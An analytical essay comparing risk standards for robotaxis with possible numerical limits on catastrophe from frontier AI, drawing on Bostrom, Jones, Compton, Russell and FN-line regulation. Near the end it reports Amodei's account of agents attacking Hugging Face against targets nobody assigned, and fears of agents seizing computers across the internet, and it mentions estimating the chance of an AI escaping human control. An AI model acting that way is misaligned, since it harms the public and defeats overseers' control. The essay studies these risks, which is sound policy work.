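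The gains also depend on which trips the vehicles replace. A small safety advantage can be cancelled out if people travel more or if the customers were already careful drivers. If drivers with half the average risk switched to a fleet that was 10 percent safer than average, each of those miles would become 80 percent more dangerous (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). The Washington Traffic Safety Commission adds that ordinary cars will probably improve too, and that people may drive differently around new safety technology. A fleet that stayed 10 percent safer than today's drivers could therefore be less safe than future drivers.

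A low threshold might also remove a company's reason to keep improving. In the simplified model, early vehicles that stayed 10 percent safer for 50 years would save only 88,000 lives. They would have to be about 45 percent safer throughout to save as many lives as the policy of waiting. Regulators could address this by raising the standard on a published schedule, which would allow the first vehicles on the road but require them to improve.

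Waymo's record weakens RAND's assumption that large safety improvements require mass adoption. The company achieved its large reduction in injury crashes with only about 4,500 cars, though it did need to drive them on public roads.

### What the substitution argument needs

The substitution argument works for robotaxis because they replace human driving, which causes a known amount of harm, and because regulators can suspend or repair a fleet that does worse than human drivers. The size of the fleet also limits the harm from a mistake. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, and human drivers would cause 2.2 deaths over that distance at the national rate. If Waymo's cars were twice as deadly, about two more people would die each year until regulators corrected the mistake.

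Frontier models have no such predecessor, but if they could cure diseases, raise incomes and help prevent pandemics, delaying them would also lead to deaths. Deaths from disease would then correspond to the deaths caused by human drivers in RAND's model, although a regulator would have to weigh these well-recorded deaths against a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

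Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die worldwide each day, mainly from disease and ageing. (Scanlon counts about 108 deaths a day on American roads in 2024.) Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might cure most of what kills those 170,000 people. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

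In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and success would extend that to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

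This compares launching now with never launching, but developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, the best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

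or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If the research achieves little, people die during the wait for almost no benefit, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

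The formula also implies that developers should launch once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, that threshold is about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's rate of 1/40 means 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent of 8 billion people. A constant rate can't reflect that most people die old. For short delays, 0.78 percent is the better figure. With it, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months, and the acceptable risk at launch is about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. The wait would be slightly shorter if the model also accounted for the aging of today's population.

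Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for risk aversion, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and uneven progress in safety research. He expects this research to advance fastest just after developers have a dangerous system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

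Others think even a modest risk justifies a much longer delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, possibly for decades. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula favours launching at once, or after about four and a half years if the actual death rate is used. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

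### Jones on growth and existential risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g* and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. People should keep using it until their consumption reaches the level *c** at which

*v*(*c**) = *g*/δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10. People should therefore use it until they are rich enough for *v* to rise to 10.

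How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, *v* reaches 10 only after a 55-fold rise in consumption, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/δ is only 5, so they should never start.

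In his other model, AI carries a single risk of extinction at launch. With 10 percent growth and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because the value of extra years of life diminishes more slowly than the value of extra consumption. If AI lowers the death rate by only a tenth, the same equation gives a cutoff of about 10 percent. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on economic growth.

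Spending on safety, like waiting, can reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on safety is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if only people alive today count. One percent of GDP is about $850 a year per American. Governments commonly value an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person.

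### When a one-year delay pays for itself

A simpler calculation avoids assumptions about 1,400-year lives. Suppose AI would prevent *D* deaths a year, a delay lasts *T* years and *N* people are alive. If the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by Δ*p*, it saves more of them than it costs when

Δ*p* × *N* > *D* × *T*

If AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, a one-year delay saves lives in expectation only if it lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion).

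| Assumption changed | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| AI would prevent only 600,000 deaths a year | 0.0075 |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.78 |
| Each death prevented adds 10 years of life, and each death in the catastrophe costs 40 | 0.019 |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 0.75 |
| Extinction would also prevent 80 billion future lives | 0.007 |

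Economic gains can raise the threshold considerably. Jones values an American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If the delay cost everyone a tenth of one year's consumption, the threshold would rise by 0.06 percentage points (0.1 ÷ 180). But postponing a jump from 2 to 10 percent growth by a year would leave people about 8 percent poorer in every later year. Over 40 years, that loss would add up to roughly 3.2 years of consumption and raise the threshold by 1.8 points. The increase would be smaller if people valued extra consumption less as they grew richer.

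Waiting may also leave people exposed to dangers that better technology could reduce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation isn't safe once risky technology exists. If advanced AI would remove a separate 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the original threshold would rise from 0.075 to 0.175 percentage points.

Whether a delay meets the threshold depends on the size of the risk and how much safety research can achieve. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 percent. If AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, a one-year delay needs to remove 1.5 percent of that risk. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the delay needs to remove 75 percent of it.

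Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months. If the research were a hundred times less productive, a year of it would still remove about 2.8 percent of the risk. That would be enough to justify a year's delay if the total risk were 5 percent, but not if it were 1 percent.

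But using all that computing power for safety would leave none for customers, so Gan also models a developer that does safety research first and then resumes development while using its spare computing power for safety. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Gan takes the 75 percent from the forecasters as an assumption, but the scenario shows that a delay is worth much more when developers use the time for safety research.

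These models also assume that a single decision-maker chooses the timing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. Therefore, if AI companies are hurrying, that does not show that hurrying is worthwhile, even for them.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

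A city can withdraw robotaxis that kill more people than expected, but nobody could correct an AI launch that killed everyone. Bostrom can reply that his calculation already counts all those deaths, and that dying of cancer during a delay is irreversible too. When the risk is uncertain, he recommends continuing to test, launching if the results are good and waiting if they are bad. But the tests he models usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Tests that weak could prevent a reckless launch, but they are a poor basis for concluding that the remaining risk is worth taking.

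The comparison with surgery also assumes a patient who can consent. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 60 more years to live and a failed one would kill everyone. Someone who now expects to live 5 years gains from any launch with a risk below 92 percent, but someone who expects 50 gains only if the risk is below 17 percent. A launch with a 40 percent risk would raise the first person's life expectancy and lower the second's. A robotaxi fleet that is safer for everyone on the road doesn't create this conflict.

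Bostrom replies that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, and that the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Delay therefore can't be treated as harmless, but his argument is weaker if narrower AI systems can provide many of the medical gains without the same danger. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify a much longer wait.

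Concern for future generations is the strongest reason not to rush. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. For a launch that brings infinite consumption, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if there are no medical gains. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would also benefit from longer lives.

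That last figure compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If a ten-year delay only postponed the longer lives, later generations would lose very little and could gain a great deal from a lower chance of extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that counting future generations could justify even very long delays. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. His defenders can add that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but the person-affecting view also excludes children born next year, and governments do plan for them.

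## Proposed numerical limits on AI catastrophe and the case for making them stricter

Bostrom and Jones ask how much risk of extinction AI's benefits could justify. Other scientists have named the highest risk they would accept, from AI or from an earlier technology. Their figures range from one in 50 to less than one in a quadrillion, and no regulator has adopted any of them for AI.

### Limits that scientists have proposed

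The oldest figure comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, told the writer Pearl Buck he would have stopped if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, later objected that no such probability had ever existed because ignition was impossible. Compton's number is therefore better evidence of what he would have accepted than of what the physicists calculated.

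A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945 and would mean about 24,000 today. American engineers aim for about the same yearly chance of failure in the main parts of a single highway bridge.

In 2025, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students revived the idea by recommending that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article copied on News Sniffer, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times stricter than the figure Buck reported.

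*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, applies Compton's limit directly to AI. It is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share its writers' views. The engineer starts from a 5 percent risk of extinction and guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut it by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in safety research by another factor of 10. Even at the high end of these guesses, a thousandfold reduction, the remaining risk would be five in 100,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

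Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposes a limit based on nuclear safety in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). If a meltdown risk of one in 10 million per year is acceptable, he argues, the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a yearly extinction risk of about one in 1,000.

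Russell's starting point is stricter than the actual rules for nuclear reactors. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American reactor operators must keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. But his final step is lenient, because extinction would kill two million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 4,000, yet he asks for its probability to be only 10 to 100 times lower than a meltdown's.

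The strictest proposed limit comes from a dispute over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Around 2000, a group of physicists calculated that the chance was at most two in 100 million, and called this bound safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that it allowed for 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Starting from existing limits on radiation risks, he proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, or one in ten billion trillion if future generations count. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well in advance.

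At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions.

| Who proposed it | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI | 2%, once | 160 million |
| Compton, for the atomic bomb | 3 in 1 million, once | 24,000 |
| Russell, for AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion per year | 8 to 80 per year |
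| Kent, for a collider | 1 in 1 quadrillion per year | 1 every 125,000 years |

### How a regulator would use a limit

In the GovAI paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) do not propose a numerical limit. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose one, and that for now the limit should inform decisions rather than determine them. A developer would model how an ability such as planning a biological attack could lead to deaths, then set a capability threshold at the level beyond which the risk would exceed the limit. If a later risk estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

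A limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model carries is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to evaluate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody can easily influence the final estimate.

The limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. A limit on biological attacks alone should likewise be lower than one covering all kinds of AI catastrophe together.

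Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, and that companies must show they meet the standard. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter system, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the result with a tolerance set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to policymakers.

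### What the car standard would permit

Policymakers could start from road deaths. Suppose automated vehicles did all American driving at a quarter of today's death rate. About 9,200 people would still die each year, or roughly 10,000, and most people would probably call that a great success. If a government allowed frontier AI the same expected toll, the highest yearly probability of an event that kills *N* people would be

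*p* = 10,000 ÷ *N*

*p* is one in 1,000 for an event that kills 10 million people and one in 800,000, or about 10⁻⁶, for an event that kills all 8 billion. At the second rate, the cumulative risk from AI would reach Compton's one-time limit of three in a million in about two and a half years.

This limit would cover all frontier models together. If a regulator divided it equally among five developers and four kinds of risk, each developer would be allowed a one-in-20,000 yearly chance of causing 10 million deaths from each kind of risk.

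The limit is loose for smaller catastrophes and tight for the largest. It allows a 10 percent yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people, far above the biology experts' forecast of 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic of at least that size. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity, it allows a yearly chance of one in 80,000. The AI experts' median forecasts for that event are roughly 25 to 110 times higher, so anyone who trusts those forecasts can argue for stricter rules without appealing to catastrophe aversion.

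Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which lets a new technology add 10⁻⁵ to a person's yearly risk of death, is weaker still. Applied to all 8 billion people, it permits 80,000 expected deaths a year. It would allow a yearly extinction probability of one in 100,000, because if an event kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event. An event that killed 10 million people at random would kill one person in 800, so MEM would allow it a yearly probability of 0.8 percent, or a 55 percent chance of at least one such event over a century.

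Another reason to be stricter with AI than with cars, even if the expected deaths are equal, is that many victims of an AI-enabled epidemic would not have benefited from the AI. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes how Dutch advisers on flood protection inferred acceptable risks from accident statistics. People appeared to accept a yearly risk of about one in 10,000 from driving, which benefits them directly, but only one in a million from a nearby factory that does nothing for them. A limit 100 times stricter for AI would allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an event that kills 10 million people.

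But these conversions leave out the benefits of AI, which more than a billion people use. In the earlier example where AI prevents 6 million deaths a year, the lives saved would offset a yearly extinction risk of 0.075 percent, which is 600 times the limit derived from cars. A regulator who accepted this argument would need evidence that a safer model couldn't provide most of those benefits.

### Adding catastrophe aversion

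A regulator who is averse to catastrophes can raise *N* to a power *a* greater than 1 and require

*p* × *N*ᵃ ≤ 10,000

When people die separately, *N* is 1 and the exponent makes no difference, so the limit for ordinary accidents stays at 10,000 deaths a year.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly probability, *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
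| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 77 million | 1 in 6.4 quadrillion |

For 10 million deaths, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ with an exponent of 1.2 and 10⁻¹⁰ with an exponent of 2. The limit also depends on the number of deaths at which the aversion begins. This formula treats a crash that kills two people as worse than two crashes that kill one each. If the aversion began only above 1,000 deaths, the limit for 10 million deaths with an exponent of 2 would be 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher than in the table.

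Regulators of chemical plants and dams apply the same idea through frequency-number lines, or FN lines. For every number *n*, engineers estimate how often an accident will kill *n* or more people. They plot these frequencies as a curve, which should stay below the line

*C*/*n*ᵅ

where *C* is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and *α* sets how steeply the line falls. A line with *α* = 1 is neutral about the size of accidents. With *α* = 2, an accident that kills 10 times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

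The Dutch line for an industrial installation has *C* = 10⁻³ and *α* = 2, according to TU Delft. It permits an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 1,000 or more deaths once in a billion years. Authorities may approve an installation that exceeds the line if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even from one that stays below it.

The exponent of 2 has a statistical rationale. Dutch advisers proposed limiting the expected number of deaths nationally plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies around its average. For a rare event, the standard deviation is about *N*√*p*. To keep it constant as *N* grows, *p* must fall in proportion to 1/*N*².

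The British rule is looser than the Dutch one, which allows an accident that kills 50 or more people only once in 2.5 million years. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, treats such an accident as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years (HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*). HSE also applies its rule flexibly. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, says its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning those that matter only because many people could die together. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that the possibility of many deaths at once should affect how regulators judge whether a safety measure costs too much.

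An FN line would suit California's definition of catastrophic risk better than a single probability, because its limit becomes stricter as the death toll rises. If the British line were extended from 50 deaths to 10 million with *α* = 1, the limit would be one in a billion per year. The Dutch line would give one in 100 quadrillion. However, both rules apply to a single installation, and their drafters were not thinking of events this large.

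Other industries' limits vary widely, so copying one doesn't settle what the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations.

### Why one large disaster might be worse

The simplest reason for catastrophe aversion is that society may not recover. After a car crash, ambulances arrive, insurers pay and courts assign blame. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that an extreme event can destroy the institutions that would normally respond to it. The damages can also exceed what any company could pay. At $10 million per life, 10 million deaths would cost $100 trillion, so the threat of having to pay compensation gives a developer too little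 reason to prevent them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would prioritize the second risk because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the social damage of losing 200 people.

Some of this damage is further deaths, which a regulator could count directly. If an attack that killed 10 million people caused a collapse that killed another 90 million, the limit derived from cars would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without any exponent. If the regulator counted those deaths and also raised the exponent because of social collapse, it would count the same harm twice.

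Extinction also prevents future generations from existing. The lowest estimate AI Impacts cites is 10 trillion future people. If each counted as much as a person alive today, the limit on extinction would be about one in a billion per year, at the strict end of Russell's range. This argument does not support a much stricter limit on disasters from which humanity would recover.

### The charge of incoherence

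Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that FN lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate this with a limit of 1/*n* accidents a year. A system that kills 10 people once every 10 years is exactly at the limit, and so is one that kills 100 people once every 100 years.

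If a regulator assesses the two systems together, the limit should double to 2/*n*. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is only 55 percent of the 0.2 allowed by the doubled limit, although neither system has changed. If the regulator kept the original limit of 0.1, the pair would fail. An AI developer could exploit this by choosing whether to have its biological and cyber risks assessed together or separately.

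A system's result under an FN line also depends only on the point where it comes closest to the limit. The system that kills 100 people once a century kills an average of one person a year. Another system could touch the same line at every death toll from 1 to 1,000 and kill an average of about 7.5 people a year, but the rule would rate the two equally.

The regulator can avoid both problems by adding up *p* × *N*ᵃ for all possible accidents instead of drawing a line. With an exponent of 1.2, the two systems score 1.6 and 2.5, and together they score 4.1. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising a total of this kind, which they call expected disutility. A regulator can therefore accept their objection to FN lines and still be averse to catastrophes.

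Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness, and this conflict is harder to remove. Suppose 100 people each face an independent 1 percent risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one, but there is a 26 percent chance of two or more. A planner averse to multiple deaths would rather let one chosen person die for certain. In a 1982 study, 100 of 118 people approved of that sacrifice, but in a later study 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

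AI regulators don't normally have to choose whom to harm, since a safeguard against engineered pandemics protects nearly everyone. A long delay to frontier AI could still force that choice, because it would lower everyone's risk of catastrophe but could keep people who are already ill from getting a treatment they need.

### Whether people hold this attitude

Most studies suggest that people are not averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on choices about lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the risk of one large accident over many small ones. Three show aversion and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

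Rheinberger's own study of road accidents found an exponent of 0.84. Applying that exponent to AI would allow a one-in-76 yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people. Probably few of the respondents would endorse that limit, which shows how risky it is to extend their answers to disasters they weren't asked about. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, too few to threaten a country's institutions.

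Survey answers also change with the wording. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 percent of participants chose a gamble over a certain outcome when researchers described the results as deaths, but 72 percent chose the certain outcome when the same results were described as lives saved. Another explanation for catastrophe acceptance is numbing, the tendency to feel each additional death less as the total rises. If numbing causes it, the answers may reflect a failure to imagine large losses rather than a considered judgement.

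These replies weaken the evidence against catastrophe aversion but provide little evidence for it. The study that found aversion to nuclear accidents suggests that people may feel differently about unfamiliar technologies they can't control, which could include AI. But a government that adopted an exponent of 2 could not claim to be following public opinion.

### Limits too small to verify

By the rule of three, it would take 30 billion years without a catastrophe, more than twice the age of the universe, to show that the yearly probability is below one in 10 billion. A developer would therefore have to rely on a theoretical argument, which could be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is one in 1,000, the total risk is at least one in 100,000, whatever the argument concludes.

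Nuclear weapons scientists made such a mistake. They were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

Aviation engineers verify their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour by testing components and making sure that no single failure can bring down the aircraft, not by waiting for crashes. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want AI developers to do the same, but acknowledge that developers understand too little about how their models work to offer strong guarantees.

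A developer could still use a moderate limit to work out how good its safeguards need to be. In the earlier example of 100 groups that might attempt a biological attack, each attempt had a one-in-100 chance of success, and the yearly risk of a successful attack was one in 1,000. If a successful attack would kill 10 million people, that risk exactly meets the limit derived from cars. With an exponent of 1.2, safeguards would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to one in 2,500. Testers could look for evidence of this 25-fold improvement, though they couldn't measure it precisely. With an exponent of 2, the chance would have to be one in a billion, and no practical test could distinguish a developer that met that target from one that missed it by a factor of 1,000.

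## What the cases share, where they differ, and which standard should change

Six differences between automated vehicles and frontier models bear on how strictly governments should limit each.

| | Automated vehicles | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human driving: 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2025 | No measured rate; biology experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% |
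| Observability | A change in injury crashes shows up within months, a change in deaths takes years | No catastrophe to count; developers test abilities instead |
| Reversibility | The operator can update or ground its fleet | The developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights |
| Who bears the risk | People on the roads where the vehicles drive | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
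| Who sets the criterion | In the EU, the manufacturer, under a legal ceiling; in California, a state agency, case by case | The developer |
| Power to stop | California can restrict a permit within days | The EU can order a withdrawal; California has to sue |

A numerical limit is harder to write for frontier models because there is no baseline and no observable harm. The permanence of published weights and the danger to people who never chose to use AI are reasons to be stricter with these models. The cases also differ in who sets the criterion and who can stop the technology, but those differences are part of the rules, so they can't justify the rules.

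### The argument from consistency

The usual complaint about the two standards rests on three premises:

1. Governments should set equally strict limits on risks that are alike in every relevant respect.
2. The risks from automated vehicles and frontier models are alike in every relevant respect.
3. Governments limit the risk from automated vehicles more strictly.

If all three are true, at least one of the limits is wrong, but the argument doesn't show which. Suppose a government allows 10 expected deaths a year from one technology and 1,000 from a relevantly similar one. It could make its limits consistent by setting both at 10, 1,000 or 100,000.

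To choose between these, the government needs to know what each limit costs and how many lives it saves, whether or not the two limits match. Suppose a review of frontier models before release cost $1 billion a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the review would pay for itself by preventing 100 expected deaths a year. It could do that by lowering the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a safety requirement for robotaxis cost the same but prevented only five deaths a year, the government should drop it.

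The second premise is also false, as the table shows, but this doesn't justify the present rules. A government that demands evidence of safety for a technology whose mistakes it can see and correct has at least as much reason to demand it for one whose mistakes could be irreversible. This version of the argument favours changing the AI rules to require evidence of safety, but it doesn't support any particular maximum probability.

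Psychology may explain how such different standards can persist. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) ask whether judgements that seem sensible separately still seem sensible together, and find that people mostly compare a case with others of the same kind. Kahneman later gave an example in which people assessed damages for a child burned when his pajamas caught fire and for a bank that lost $10 million to another bank's dishonesty. People awarded the bank more when each saw only one case, but those who saw both raised the child's award above the bank's.

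A vehicle authority may compare a robotaxi with a taxi, just as a developer may compare its new model with its previous one. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither would show that a fleet expected to kill one person every two years needs advance approval while a frontier model doesn't. Sunstein and colleagues studied punishments rather than risk limits, so applying their findings here is conjecture.

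They also describe a translation problem, in which people often agree on which conduct is worse but differ widely when they convert that judgement into dollars or years in prison. Similarly, scientists' proposed limits on extinction risk may differ so widely because people who all consider extinction terrible have no shared scale for converting that view into a probability.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest "coherence commissions" to compare rules across fields and correct the worst anomalies. They accept that a coherent system can still be a bad one and that achieving coherence may take more effort than it is worth. They wrote *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* in reply to critics including the law professor Mark Kelman, who doubts that coherence matters so much. In Kahneman's example, people knew which award to change because they thought a child's injury was worse than a bank's loss. A commission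 comparing a few predictable road deaths with a small, disputed chance of ten million deaths would have no such obvious ranking.

### Stricter rules for frontier AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents working together against targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can now study these faults directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

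His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. A government agency or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release or its training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the whole industry's rate of progress.

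Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. But Amodei says nobody should rely on self-regulation, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

None of the five principles sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Amodei argues that building AI isn't like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, but that isn't an argument against a limit. Europe limits the risk of a car crash even though that risk also depends on how the manufacturer builds the car.

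Critics distrust the source of these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's draft bill gives some grounds for suspicion, because it would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but not to oppose binding rules, which Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also favours.

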